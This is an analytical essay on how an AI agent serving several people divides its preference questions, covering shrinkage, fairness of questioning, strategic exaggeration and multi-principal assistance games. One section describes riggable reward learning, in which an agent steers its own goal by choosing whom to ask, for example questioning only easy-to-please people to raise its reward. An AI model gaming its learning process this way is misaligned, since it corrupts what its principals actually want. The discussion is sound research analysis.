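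The effect depends on the agent asking only which item is better. If it could also ask "by how much?", a careful teacher might tell it in one answer what it would otherwise have to infer from many mistakes. Freedman and colleagues suggest that the professor with a *β* of 0.01 may sometimes be more informative than the one with a *β* of 50. But the first professor prefers applied papers to benchmark papers between 50% and 51% of the time, whether applied papers are worth 8 or 6. The agent would need tens of thousands of his answers to tell these two cases apart reliably, and the experiments lasted 1,000 days.

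### Why the best informant can't speak for everyone

Both papers assume that all the teachers share one utility function and that their answers differ only because some make more mistakes than others. Freedman and colleagues treat how to combine different values as out of scope, and Barnett and colleagues leave teachers with different reward functions to future research.

The agent can replace a careless person's answer with a careful person's if the two share a utility function, but not if each has their own. If Ben answers carelessly, Ana's careful answer doesn't help the agent learn what he wants unless their preferences are correlated. The agent has to ask Ben again, perhaps more simply, or accept that it doesn't know.

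An agent using this method can also mistake disagreement for unreliability. Freedman and colleagues show how to estimate people's relative *β* values from how often each person prefers the better of the same two items. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe all have a *β* of 1, and that their margins are +3 for Ana, −4 for Ben and +0.5 for Chloe. If asked many times, Ana would say "lake" 95% of the time, Ben 2% and Chloe 62%. If the agent assumes that the lake is better for everyone by the same amount, it will conclude that Chloe is only one-sixth as rational as Ana. Ben's answers fit the model best with a *β* of 0, the lowest value allowed, so the agent will treat him as someone who answers at random and stop asking him, even though he has the strongest preference of the three.

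Zhao and colleagues' model is more flexible because, like Azari Soufiani and colleagues' model, it lets people's utilities vary with their recorded attributes. An employee's answers therefore help predict a manager's preferences only as far as those attributes account for the differences between the two people.

For a question of fact, such as whether the road to the lake is open, the agent should ask whoever is most likely to know. Even then, one reliability score per person may be too crude. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that many methods for selecting teachers assume that a person's expertise is the same in every context. For subjective questions, *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) argues against relying on a single source of correct answers and discusses choosing respondents to represent a range of views,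 including those of minorities.

### Who does the answering

Suppose the agent books ten trips, with the same prices and the same uncertainty each time. Under the best plan, Ana answers ten questions and Ben answers an average of five, although his answers are worth more. Whether this is unfair to Ana depends on what the prices measure. If they measure effort, Ana's ten answers take 2 units in total and Ben's five take 5, so he bears the greater burden. But if an answer takes either of them a minute, and Ben's price is five times Ana's only because his salary is, then Ana spends twice as much time answering as he does just because she earns less.

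Availability can have a similar effect. If the agent tries to avoid waiting, people who reply promptly will get more questions, and people who want to be left alone have a reason to reply slowly. Freedman and colleagues warn that experts' higher prices may reflect existing privilege, and that seniority, education or cultural background may bias estimates of rationality. The agent could then ask some groups too rarely. They suggest limiting how unequally the agent may divide its questions and auditing its reliability estimates.

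### Nobody answers more than alone

One possible standard of fairness is that joining a group should not increase anyone's share of the work. Cohen and Shao (2023), in *Incentivized Collaboration in Active Learning*, call this **individual rationality**. In their model, several people each have a set of items to label, and one unknown rule determines all the correct labels. If *Q<sub>i</sub>* is the expected number of labels that person *i* has to provide, a method is individually rational when

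$$Q_i(\text{together})\le Q_i(\text{alone})\qquad\text{for every person } i.$$

One of their examples can be put in terms of expenses. A company's spending limit is equally likely to be 20, 40, 60 or 80 euros. One office has receipts for 25, 50 and 75 euros, and another has receipts for 30, 45, 55 and 70. Each office wants to know which of its receipts exceed the limit, and a check shows this for one receipt. Each office would need two checks alone but needs only one if they work together. The first office checks its 50-euro receipt, which leaves two possible limits, and the second can then check one of its own receipts to find out which limit is right.

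Cohen and Shao prove that a method that minimises the total number of labels is always individually rational, meaning that it never requires more labels from anyone than she would need alone. If it did, the group could let her label her own items first and reuse the results whenever the method needed a label for one of them. The total would then be smaller, so the original method would not have minimised it.

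However, finding the best method is NP-hard, and the usual shortcut, which always picks the item that splits the remaining possibilities most evenly, can be very unfair. Cohen and Shao construct a case with two people, one of whom has *n* items. She needs to label only a constant number of them on average when she is alone, but in the group that average grows in proportion to *n*.

Their remedy first calculates each person's expected workload alone and in the group. Anyone who would do more work in the group labels their own items separately. The shared procedure then runs as before, but uses those people's existing labels instead of asking them again. This makes the procedure individually rational without increasing the expected total number of labels. The method requires extra computation and has to know in advance which items everyone has.

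A stricter version requires everyone to do less work than they would alone. This is impossible if other people's labels reveal nothing about someone's items. Where it is possible, Cohen and Shao achieve it by occasionally labelling everyone else's items first and asking the remaining person only for what is still unknown. This raises the expected total by at most *ε*, which can be arbitrarily small.

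Individual rationality still allows a very unequal division of work. If two people have identical items, one can do all the labelling and the other none, because neither does more than they would alone. The guarantee also holds only on average, so an unlucky person may do more work than they would have alone.

The result that the best method is individually rational doesn't carry over to joint decisions. Suppose the agent knows that Ana prefers the lake, by either 1 or 3 with equal probability, and that Ben prefers the city by 2. If it served only Ana, it could book the lake without asking her. When it serves both, the better trip depends on how strongly Ana prefers the lake, and asking her raises their expected total benefit by 0.5. If the agent promised never to ask anyone more than it would when serving that person alone, it would have to give up this gain.

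## How unequal questioning makes an agent favour some people

An agent often has good reasons to ask fewer questions of people who reply more slowly, answer less carefully or care less about the decision. But it then learns less about their preferences. Even if the agent gives everybody's utility the same weight, it will tend to favour the people whose preferences it knows best.

### Why one answer counts for less than nine

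Suppose an agent chooses between a lake and a city for two people, Dana and Eli, by adding up their margins. Before it asks anything, it believes that each margin follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance *t*. When it asks people how much they prefer the lake, each answer equals the true margin plus an independent random error with variance *s*, because people judge their own preferences imperfectly. After *n* answers with average *x̄*, Bayes' rule gives the estimate

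$$\hat M=k\,\bar x,\qquad k=\frac{nt}{nt+s}.$$

Since *k* is less than 1, the agent always estimates a weaker preference than the person reported, which statisticians call **shrinkage**. This makes sense because a strong answer is probably strong partly due to error. With more answers, the errors cancel out and *k* approaches 1. If *t* and *s* are both 1, *k* is 0.5 after one answer and 0.9 after nine.

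Now suppose Dana's true margin is +1 and Eli's is −1.5, so the city is better by 0.5 in total. The agent asks Dana nine times and Eli once, and each person's average answer happens to equal their true margin. The agent estimates Dana's margin at 0.9 and Eli's at −0.75. The sum is +0.15, so it wrongly books the lake. If it had asked each person five times and heard the same averages, *k* would have been 0.83 for both. The sum would have been about −0.42, and the agent would have booked the city.

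If the agent's beliefs about the margins and errors are right, no other way of using the answers gives a higher expected total. Eli still loses, because the agent has less evidence about him and so, out of caution, treats him as if he cared less than he says.

### How often this changes the outcome

The same calculation works for random margins. The agent's estimate of the total has a correlation of *k*<sub>1</sub>/√(*k*<sub>1</sub> + *k*<sub>2</sub>) with Dana's true margin, where *k*<sub>1</sub> is her shrinkage factor and *k*<sub>2</sub> is Eli's. When two normally distributed quantities have mean 0 and correlation *ρ*, their signs agree with probability ½ + arcsin(*ρ*)/π. This is the probability that the agent picks the option Dana prefers, and swapping *k*<sub>1</sub> and *k*<sub>2</sub> gives the probability for Eli. The last column shows the expected total margin, counting the city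 as 0. An agent that asked nothing would expect 0.

| Questions to Dana and Eli | Choice matches Dana's preference | Choice matches Eli's preference | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0.40 |
| 9 and 1 | 77.5% | 63.9% | 0.47 |
| 5 and 5 | 72.3% | 72.3% | 0.52 |
| Full knowledge of both | 75% | 75% | 0.56 |

With nine questions to Dana and one to Eli, Dana gets her preferred option more often than she would if the agent knew everything. Part of her advantage comes from Eli getting his less often. If the agent starts with one answer from each and asks Dana eight more questions, the expected total rises from 0.40 to 0.47, but Eli's chance of getting his preferred option falls from 66.7% to 63.9%. So Eli has a reason to object to more questions for Dana even if the agent would not have asked him any instead.

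Dividing the questions equally is also the most efficient choice here, because the two people's answers are equally informative and require the same effort. An agent that maximized only the total would have no reason to ask Dana nine questions and Eli one. It might still do so if Dana is always online and Eli is not.

### When the agent expects people to be typical

A prior mean of 0 pulls every estimate towards indifference. If the agent knows that most people like the lake, it can use a positive prior mean, which pulls estimates towards the lake instead. Suppose the prior mean is +1. After one answer of −1.5 from Eli, the agent estimates his margin at 1 − 0.5 × 2.5 = −0.25. Dana's true margin is also +1, so the agent gets hers right without asking her anything. Even then, the agent needs five answers from Eli before it chooses the city. The agent may therefore have to ask someone with unusual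 tastes many more questions to understand them as well as it understands someone with typical tastes.

Park and colleagues warn that a chatbot that fills in unstated preferences may favour the majority's tastes. In the earlier example of their model, with ten preferences per user, the two types of user were equally common. Suppose instead that 80% of users belong to one type and 20% to the other, and that a question is still as bad for the user as a wrong guess.

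| Questions asked | Utility of a majority user | Utility of a minority user | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 1 | 7.40 |
| One | 7.38 | 7.38 | 7.38 |

A chatbot that maximises average utility asks no questions, which raises the average by 0.02 but makes minority users lose more than six points. Park and colleagues conclude that the right number of questions depends on how much the designer dislikes inequality, and that asking more can reduce inequality. In their model, each user answers questions for their own benefit. An agent serving a group could question only the people it suspects have unusual tastes, without disturbing the majority.

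### Four things an agent could equalise

"Treating people equally" could mean giving them the same number of questions, the same representation accuracy, the same influence on decisions or the same burden. **Representation accuracy** is how closely the agent's model of a person matches that person's true preferences. Influence here means how often the agent's choice matches what the person wants. These aims can require dividing the same total number of questions quite differently.

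Suppose Eli finds the questions harder than Dana does. His errors have a variance of 4 instead of 1, and he needs two minutes per answer while she needs one. Both margins still have a prior variance of 1, and the agent can ask ten questions.

| Aim | Questions to Dana and Eli | *k* for Dana and Eli | Choice matches Dana and Eli | Minutes for Dana and Eli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 5 and 5 | 0.83 and 0.56 | 75.0% and 65.6% | 5 and 10 |
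| Equal accuracy and influence | 2 and 8 | 0.67 and 0.67 | 69.6% and 69.6% | 2 and 16 |
| Nearly equal burden | 7 and 3 | 0.88 and 0.43 | 77.8% and 62.2% | 7 and 6 |
| Highest expected total | 4 and 6 | 0.80 and 0.60 | 73.6% and 66.9% | 4 and 12 |

If the agent asks Dana and Eli the same number of questions, it understands Dana much better. To understand them equally well, it has to ask Eli four times as many questions as Dana, and Eli then spends eight times as long answering. The expected total is between 0.46 and 0.47 in every row, so these divisions barely differ in efficiency, although they make a clear difference to Eli.

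Accuracy and influence coincide in this example only because both people usually care equally about the decision. If Dana's margins are typically twice as large as Eli's and the agent knows both exactly, its choice matches hers 85.2% of the time and his 64.8%. If two people instead have identical preferences and a third, who cares as much as each of them, has independent ones, the pair get their way as often as Dana does and the third person as often as Eli. In both cases the difference comes from adding up utilities, not from how the questions are divided.

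A better test of the questioning therefore compares each person's influence with what it would be if the agent knew everything. By that test, asking Dana nine times and Eli once in the original example gives Dana 2.5 percentage points too much influence and Eli 11.1 points too little.

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, focus on accuracy. They study how to divide human feedback among people when a language model guesses the rest of their preferences, and the result serves as training data for another model. If person *i* has *M* preferences to record, their measure is

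$$U_i=1-\frac1M\sum_{j\ \text{not asked}}\mathbb E\big[(\hat p_{ij}-Y_{ij})^2\big].$$

Here *Y<sub>ij</sub>* is 1 or 0, depending on which of two responses the person prefers, and *p̂<sub>ij</sub>* is the model's predicted probability that *Y<sub>ij</sub>* is 1. A preference the agent has asked about adds no error.

They prove that an agent that maximises the average of this measure can fail a group whose needs it could have met. For example, suppose Dana and Eli have ten preferences each, and the agent can ask ten questions in total. The expected squared error of a guess is 0.2 for Dana's preferences and 0.3 for Eli's. Asking Eli all ten questions gives the highest average accuracy, 0.9, with 1 for him and 0.8 for Dana. But if Dana has severe allergies and needs an accuracy of 1, while Eli needs only 0.7, the agent should ask her all ten. Asking Dana four questions and Eli six would give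 them equal accuracy, at 0.88 each.

### Is it harmless to leave someone out?

A natural defence of unequal questioning is that people lose nothing by going unasked if their answers could not have changed the decision. In the trip for three, Ana's and Chloe's answers could not change the decision once Ben has answered. Chloe gets her preferred trip exactly as often as she would if the agent knew everything, and asking her would only take up her time. She has little influence because she cares less, not because the agent has misjudged her.

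The defence depends on the agent being right about how much Chloe could care. It believes her margin is +0.5 or −0.5. Suppose her margin is really −4, because she can't swim and dreads the lake. If Ben's margin is +4 and Ana's is −1, the city is better by 1, but the agent books the lake. It also never discovers its mistake, because the same false belief led it to conclude that asking her was pointless.

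Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, raise a similar concern about choosing questions for their expected informativeness. Research in moral psychology suggests that the method's assumptions about people's preferences may not hold for moral judgments. In their simulations, the method could still work if people's preferences were fairly stable and free of noise and the type of model the agent used could roughly represent them. The danger is greatest for someone whose preferences don't fit the model, and that person's answers may also seem least useful to the agent.

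The defence must also hold for everyone the agent leaves out, as a group. In the earlier example of ten newcomers, no single answer could change the agent's choice, but all ten together could. The agent can therefore truthfully tell each newcomer that their answer would make no difference, and still make a choice that the ten answers together would have overturned.

### From one decision to a series

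Repeating a decision doesn't by itself weaken the defence. If the agent planned twenty trips with the same stakes, Chloe's answer would not matter for any of them. It would matter if the team later had to choose a restaurant and Ana's and Ben's margins cancelled out. The agent could then ask her, but if it had no questions left or had to book at once, it would have to guess and would be wrong half the time.

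The case of Dana and Eli is more troubling. After nine answers from Dana and one from Eli, the agent estimates the total at +0.15. One more answer from Eli has an EVOI of about 0.10, while a tenth from Dana has an EVOI of only about 0.002. Suppose a question is worth asking only if its EVOI exceeds 0.15. For a single decision, the agent is right not to ask Eli again. But if it makes twenty decisions that depend on the same two margins, and judges the question by one decision at a time, it never asks and makes the same mistake twenty times. Compared with choosing the city every time, Dana gains 20, Eli loses 30 and the total falls by 10. These losses don't average out, because they all come from the same estimate.

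An agent that counted the later uses of an answer would ask Eli again, since two uses are enough to justify the cost.

### When early answers decide who gets later questions

An early imbalance in questioning often corrects itself. If the agent starts out equally uncertain about everyone and *t* and *s* are both 1, a person's first answer raises *k* by 1/2, the second by 1/6 and the third by 1/12. An agent that has asked Dana one question and Eli none will therefore learn more by asking Eli next than by asking Dana again.

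This correction can fail if the agent learns from the first answers who has the most at stake. Suppose the agent serves three people and can ask one question before each decision. Each person's preference changes from one decision to the next, but the strength of that preference stays the same. A "strong" person always has a margin of +3 or −3 and a "mild" one +0.5 or −0.5, with both signs equally likely. The agent thinks each person has a 10% chance of being strong, and an answer reveals that person's exact margin for the decision.

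Before the first decision, asking any of the three people has an EVOI of 0.375, so the agent picks Dana at random. She says +3. For the next decision, asking her has an EVOI of 1.5, while asking either of the others still has an EVOI of 0.375. The agent asks Dana again, then and before every later decision. If her preferences had turned out to be mild, the EVOI of asking her would have fallen to 0.25 and the agent would have asked someone else, so it keeps asking the first person it finds with strong preferences.

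If Eli also has a strong preference, the agent never finds out. Its choice matches Dana's preference every time and Eli's only half the time. With full knowledge, it would match each of them 75% of the time. Alternating questions between Dana and Eli would also match each of them 75% of the time, with the same expected total as always asking Dana. But the agent would first have to ask Eli a question that it expects to be worth less, and an agent that maximises the sum has no reason to do this.

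The agent can also keep questioning the same people if it is too confident about everyone else. This can happen when it stores a guess about Eli as if it were his answer. Its recorded *n* for him then grows without any new evidence, so *k* rises and the value of asking him appears to fall.

### Choosing the answer by choosing whom to ask

In both of these cases, the agent is trying to find out what everyone wants. A different problem arises if the agent can earn a higher reward by learning one answer rather than another. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and then adopts the answer as its goal. A child who wants to be a banker gets a reward of 10 for becoming one, while a child who wants to be a doctor gets a reward of 1 for becoming one. If the child knows that its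 mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose its career by choosing which parent to ask.

Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable, because the learner can push it towards a goal that is easier to achieve. If both parents are certain to give the same answer, the process is uninfluenceable, and asking either parent just reveals a fact. In an intermediate case, each parent is independently equally likely to name either career. The child can't improve the odds of hearing "banker" by choosing which parent to ask, but when the parents disagree, its goal still depends on which one it asked.

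An agent that aims to maximise the sum of everyone's true utilities has the same goal whomever it questions. Its choice of respondents affects only how accurately it estimates those utilities. If its designers instead reward it for satisfying the preferences people have stated, it can do well by questioning only people who are easy to please.

### Exaggerating to regain influence

So far, everyone has answered honestly. But Eli can respond to a low *k* by overstating his preference. If he knows that the agent will halve his answer, he can say −3 instead of −1.5. The agent then correctly estimates his margin at −1.5 and gets a sum of −0.6, so it books the city, which is the right decision in this case.

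The agent does worse on average because doubling an answer also doubles its error. If Eli always doubles his one answer and Dana gives nine honest ones, his chance of getting his preferred option rises from 63.9% to 70.0%, while Dana's falls from 77.5% to 67.7%. The expected total drops from 0.47 to 0.45.

Eli also has no reason to stop at doubling, and Dana can exaggerate too. Suppose the agent accepts only answers between −3 and +3, and both give the most extreme answer every time. The agent then estimates Dana's margin at 2.7 and Eli's at −1.5, so Dana wins. The person with more questions keeps the advantage even when everyone exaggerates as much as possible.

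A person can also gain influence by repeating an answer. If Eli sends the same answer nine times and the agent mistakes the copies for independent answers, his *k* rises from 0.5 to 0.9. In *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning*, Sim, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem among companies and hospitals that pool data to train a shared model. Under some common ways of valuing data, a contributor can earn a larger reward by submitting duplicates. They propose valuing each contribution by how well it helps to predict a test set that the contributors haven't seen. They prove that honesty then earns the largest reward on average, provided that the contributors agree on a statistical model and believe the others' data to be genuine. This works because everyone is helping to learn the same facts. The agent has no such test set for Eli's preferences,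 because only Eli knows them.

### Multi-principal assistance games

Research on AI alignment has studied dishonest answers with a model called the assistance game, in which a person and a robot both try to maximise the person's reward function, but only the person knows what it is. Fickinger and colleagues extended this to several people in the **multi-principal assistance game**. The robot tries to maximise a welfare function, while each person cares only about their own rewards. People teach the robot by demonstrating what they like.

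They call a procedure for combining demonstrations "straightforward" if each person has one strategy that is best whatever the others do. Using a theorem that Allan Gibbard proved in 1973, they show that straightforward procedures are very limited when people care little about the direct results of their own demonstrations. Those that don't involve chance either allow only two possible outcomes or let one person decide alone.

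The choice between the lake and the city falls under the first exception. If the agent asks only "lake or city?" and an extra vote for an option can never hurt it, people do best by answering honestly. But a straightforward procedure doesn't have to produce honest answers. To learn how strongly people feel, the agent has to ask a question that rewards exaggeration. If it asks how much people prefer the lake and adds up the replies, for example, everyone does best by naming the largest number allowed.

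Fickinger and colleagues tested this on a grid of 30 squares. Two simulated people each showed the robot one path, and the robot inferred a single set of preferences from both. The second person gave weights of 0.9, 1 and 0 to three features of the squares. He did best by showing the path he really preferred when the first person cared only about the first feature, but he did better with a misleading path when the first person cared only about the third. His incentive to mislead the robot therefore depended on how much the two people disagreed.

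In a second paper, the same researchers and Andrew Critch show what the misleading path looks like. Suppose the robot imitates the average of two demonstrations. Dana's path visits the lake twice, and Eli wants the robot to visit it six times. Eli can get this result by visiting the lake ten times in his own demonstration, because the average of two and ten is six. For the method they studied, a person can quickly calculate the best false demonstration, so the calculation is not hard enough to protect against this.

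The paper also discusses Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Within 24 hours, a group of pranksters had taught it to make racist comments by sending it a great many extreme messages. The extremeness of the messages corresponds to exaggeration in the case of Eli, and their number corresponds to repetition. The paper addresses only the extremeness. An agent that decides whom to ask is less exposed to the number of messages, unless it also learns from messages that people send unasked.

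### Making dishonesty costly

People have less reason to give a false demonstration if they have to live with its results. Let *β* be the weight a person gives to the reward from his or her own demonstration, relative to the reward from what the robot does later. If rewards are whole numbers from 0 to *M*, a person loses at least *β* by giving a false demonstration and gains at most *M* by misleading the robot, so lying never benefits the person when *β* is greater than *M*. If rewards can take any value, the required *β* also depends on the gap between the person's best and second-best options, and it becomes very large for someone who is almost indifferent between them. In the grid experiment, the second person had a reason to be honest once *β* exceeded 100.

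A smaller *β* can still help. Suppose that three people vote for one of three options, with ties broken at random, and that each person's utilities add up to 1. If the other two split their votes between Eli's second and third choices, an honest vote produces a three-way tie, which is worth 1/3 to him on average. He gains by voting for his second choice if it is worth more than 1/3. If he also receives the option he votes for, with equal importance, he gains only if twice the value of his second choice exceeds the value of his first plus 1/3. With values of 0.55, 0.4 and 0.05, he would lie if only the group's result counted, but not if he also received the option he voted for. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that adding this individual outcome reduces the share of possible preferences that give a person a reason to lie from 1/3 to 1/9.

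They also propose a procedure in which the robot decides who acts. Each person gets as many turns as there are options, and the robot carries out a person's choice only the first time they pick it. Because people prefer to receive rewards sooner, they choose the options in order from best to worst, which lets the robot learn their full rankings. The best possible welfare is then at most a factor that grows like √(*M* log *M*) times what the robot achieves, where *M* is now the number of options. This guarantee is weak, but everyone gets the same number of turns.

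An agent that only asks questions has none of these protections. Saying "city" doesn't send Eli to the city, so a false answer doesn't directly harm him. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines training on people's comparisons as strategyproof if nobody can get a model they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. A looser version allows a gain of at most *ε*.

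### Bending early answers to steer later questions

When the agent chooses each question after hearing the previous answer, people can also lie to influence what it asks next. *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (Echenique and Prasad, 2019) studies this problem in economic experiments with one respondent. A procedure is **incentive-compatible** if honesty serves the respondent best.

In one of their examples, an experimenter wants to know what sum of money a person considers as good as a lottery. Suppose that the possible sums are $10, $20 and so on up to $70, and that he values the lottery at $30. To save questions, the experimenter starts in the middle and halves the range each time. At the end, she picks one of the questions at random and gives him what he chose. If he is honest, she asks about $40, $20 and $30, and he chooses the $40, the lottery and the $30, which are worth about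 $33 to him on average. If he pretends that the lottery is worth $50, he turns down the $40, which leads her to offer larger sums in the later questions, $60 and then $50. He ends up with the lottery, $60 or $50, worth about $47 to him on average.

Echenique and Prasad show that the experimenter can often still learn the truth. If she raises the sum step by step and chooses the payment probabilities suitably, a person whose true answer is one of the listed sums will overstate it by exactly one step, so she can correct for it. She can also halve the range with each question if she makes the payment depend only on the final answer. The number of questions then grows only with the logarithm of the precision she wants. But for preferences in general, their method must search through every possible type of person, and the number of questions can grow exponentially.

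These solutions don't carry over easily to an agent with several principals. The experimenter pays one person based on that person's own choice, but Dana and Eli receive the same trip, which depends on both of their answers. They may also want to influence who gets the next question. In the example with strong and mild people, anyone who falsely answers "+3" before the first decision will get every later question. The agent will assume this person has the most at stake, even though they may just have been the first to exaggerate.

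### What researchers have measured

No one appears to have published a measurement of this bias in AI assistants that serve several people. The closest evidence comes from recommender systems, which learn more about people who use them more. *Fairness in Recommendation* (2022), a survey of the field, uses online shopping data to compare the most active 5% of users with the other 95%. Three recommendation models all served the active users significantly better, as measured by the F1 score, which combines the share of recommended items that were relevant with the share of relevant items that the system recommended.

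Shrinkage would produce this pattern, but it may not be the cause, because active users may also have more predictable tastes. These users generate data by shopping, whereas an agent decides whom to question. They also receive separate recommendations, so no joint decision favours one user over another. The results may also depend on how researchers group the users. *Experiments on Generalizability of User-Oriented Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2022) repeated an earlier study and found that the definition of the advantaged and disadvantaged groups strongly affected how well a method for reducing the gap worked.

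*User-oriented Fairness in Recommendation* (2021) measures unfairness as the difference in average recommendation quality between more and less active users. A similar measure for a group assistant would have to compare the joint decisions with each person's true preferences. Current experiments with groups don't make this comparison. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) studies groups of three people who divide money among charities with a language model's help. It measures inequality by how much the members of a group differ in the number of turns they take. This doesn't show whose preferences prevailed, because a quiet member may still get the division she wants.

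A direct test could give an assistant the same total number of answers, divided equally among users in one condition and unequally in another. *CoPL* (2025), a study of models that learn individual users' preferences, has one version of its data in which every user provides exactly eight comparisons and another in which users provide eight on average. To test for bias in joint decisions, researchers would have to add a decision that affects all the users and check whose preferences it matched.

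Unequal data will remain common even if agents learn to divide their questions well, because agents will often start from records people have already left. The same problem arises in *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026), which ranks AI models by users' votes. Its method protects sufficiently large groups of like-minded users, but only if the system can choose which models each user compares. It is still an open question how to represent people fairly when they have already contributed different numbers of comparisons.

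## Rules for dividing questions more fairly

An agent that can still choose whom to question needs a rule for dividing its questions. The simplest rules depend only on how much random error each person's answers contain. Others guarantee everyone a minimum number of questions or a minimum accuracy. The most developed rule assigns an explicit value to understanding each person better.

### Three aims and three proportions

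Suppose again that Dana and Eli answer with random errors, which have a variance of 1 for Dana and 4 for Eli. This time the agent has no prior belief about their margins and simply averages each person's answers. If person *i*'s answers have a noise variance of *s<sub>i</sub>* and the agent asks *n<sub>i</sub>* questions, the expected squared error of the average is

$$e_i=\frac{s_i}{n_i}.$$

The agent has *N* questions for *m* people. To ask everyone equally often, it gives each person *N*/*m* questions. To make everyone's error equal, it must give each person a number of questions *n<sub>i</sub>* proportional to their noise variance *s<sub>i</sub>*, so that *s<sub>i</sub>*/*n<sub>i</sub>* is the same for everyone.

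The division with the smallest total error lies between these two. Asking person *i* one more question lowers that person's error by about *s<sub>i</sub>*/*n<sub>i</sub>*². As long as this figure is higher for Eli than for Dana, the agent can lower the total by moving a question from her to him. At the best division, the figure is the same for everyone, so each person's number of questions is proportional to the square root of their *s<sub>i</sub>*. With 30 questions, the results are as follows.

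| Aim | Questions in proportion to | Questions to Dana and Eli | Error for Dana and Eli | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 1 | 15 and 15 | 0.067 and 0.267 | 0.333 |
| Smallest total error | √*s* | 10 and 20 | 0.100 and 0.200 | 0.300 |
| Equal errors | *s* | 6 and 24 | 0.167 and 0.167 | 0.333 |

Asking Eli and Dana the same number of questions leaves Eli with four times Dana's error. Even an agent that cares only about the total error should ask Eli twice as many questions as Dana.

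The first and last rows have the same total error because both rules always produce a total of *m*/*N* times the sum of the noise variances. An agent that now asks everyone equally often could therefore equalise the errors without raising the total, although Dana's error would more than double.

One compromise is to minimise the sum of the *squared* errors, which penalises large errors more heavily. The number of questions each person gets is then proportional to *s*<sup>2/3</sup>, or about 8.5 for Dana and 21.5 for Eli. Another is to minimise the total error but count Eli's error *w* times. His number of questions is then proportional to √(*ws*), so doubling his weight raises it relative to Dana's by only 41%. To make the errors equal, the agent has to give him four times her weight.

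These rules require the agent to know how noisy each person's answers are. It can find out by repeating a question and seeing how much the answers differ, but the repeats use up part of the budget. If it wrongly believes that Eli is as reliable as Dana, it will ask each of them 15 questions under all three rules.

### Few questions reverse the order

An agent without a prior knows nothing about a person until it asks them something, so these rules always give everyone some questions. An agent with a prior can guess a person's preferences before asking, so a first answer from someone who answers very unreliably may add so little that the agent does better to ask somebody else.

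Suppose both margins have a prior variance of 1, Dana's noise variance is still 1, and Eli's is 16. The shrinkage factor from the previous section is then *k* = *n*/(*n* + *s*). It is also the fraction by which the answers reduce the agent's initial uncertainty about a person, measured by variance. An agent that maximises the sum of the two *k* values therefore minimises its total remaining uncertainty. If it chooses between two options by adding up the margins, it also gets the highest expected total.

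The best division again makes the next question equally useful for both people:

$$\frac{s_D}{(n_D+s_D)^2}=\frac{s_E}{(n_E+s_E)^2}.$$

With these variances, this simplifies to *n<sub>E</sub>* = 4*n<sub>D</sub>* − 12. Eli gets nothing until Dana has had three questions.

| Budget | Questions to Dana and Eli | *k* for Dana and Eli |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 and 0 | 0.75 and 0 |
| 8 | 4 and 4 | 0.80 and 0.20 |
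| 18 | 6 and 12 | 0.86 and 0.43 |
| 30 | 8 and 22 | 0.89 and 0.58 |

The third question goes to Dana because it raises Dana's *k* by 0.083, while a first question to Eli would raise his by only 0.059. The fourth goes to Eli because another question to Dana would add only 0.05. With eight questions, each person gets four, and with more than eight, Eli gets more than Dana. As the budget grows, the division approaches the square-root rule, under which Eli gets four times as many questions as Dana.

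The same aim can lead an agent to ignore an unreliable respondent or to question him more than anyone else, depending only on how many questions it can ask. An agent that serves several people can usually ask only a few, so it is more likely to ignore him.

Equality also requires a larger loss. With 17 questions, the agent can make the two *k* values equal only by asking Dana once and Eli 16 times, which gives each of them 0.50. Asking Dana 6 times and Eli 11 times gives the highest sum, with 0.86 for Dana and 0.41 for Eli. Compared with that division, equalising would lower Dana's value by 0.36 and raise Eli's by only 0.09.

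### A minimum for everyone

One remedy for neglect is a quota, which guarantees each person a certain number of questions before the agent divides the rest freely. With three questions and a quota of one each, the agent asks Dana twice and Eli once. This lowers the sum of the *k* values only slightly, from 0.75 to 0.73. But the quota does little for Eli. His *k* is now 0.06, so the agent discounts 94% of what he says and understands him little better than before.

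A quota is more useful when the agent doesn't know who has strong preferences. In the earlier example of three people, the agent kept questioning Dana because she was the first person it found to care strongly, and it never discovered that Eli cared as much. A quota of one question each would have revealed this. The agent estimates that each of the two extra questions is worth 0.375, compared with 1.5 for asking Dana again, so the quota means a one-time loss of 2.25 in expected value. Questions to Dana and Eli are then equally valuable, so the agent still needs a tie-breaking rule, such as taking turns.

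### The same accuracy for everyone

The agent can set a common accuracy target and question each person until it reaches that target, instead of guaranteeing a number of questions. The number of questions then varies with how noisy each person's answers are. In the model above, reaching a *k* of 0.8 takes 4*s* answers, which is 4 from someone with a noise variance of 1, 16 from someone with a variance of 4 and 64 from someone with a variance of 16.

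Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) used a common target in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*. They wanted to learn how people weigh six outcomes of the American system for allocating donor hearts:

- the years of life gained per heart
- survival on the waiting list
- the share of patients who receive a transplant within a year
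- the transplant rate among socio-economically disadvantaged patients
- the transplant rate among patients who are biologically hard to match
- the distance each heart travels

In earlier studies, participants chose which of two patients should come first. In this one, they compared two possible results of the whole system, so that an optimisation program could look for the policy that best achieved what they wanted. They could answer that the two results were too close to choose between.

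The method assumes that a participant's utility is a weighted sum of the six outcomes, and it estimates the weights in two phases. The first phase lasts at most 30 questions. It keeps track of all the weights that fit the answers so far and asks a comparison that cuts through the middle of this set. The second phase starts with a large collection of candidate outcomes. It has the participant rank a random sample of them by pairwise comparison, discards every candidate that the ranking rules out as the best, and repeats. The first phase's approach works quickly in practice, but there is no limit on how many questions it might need to reach a given accuracy. For the second, there is a limit on the expected number. The method stops when the estimated weights are guaranteed to be within a distance of 0.05 of the true ones, assuming the answers contain no errors.

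The 26 people who finished needed 39.8 questions on average, but one needed 17 and another needed 74. The method had to ask the second person more than four times as many questions as the first to understand both equally well.

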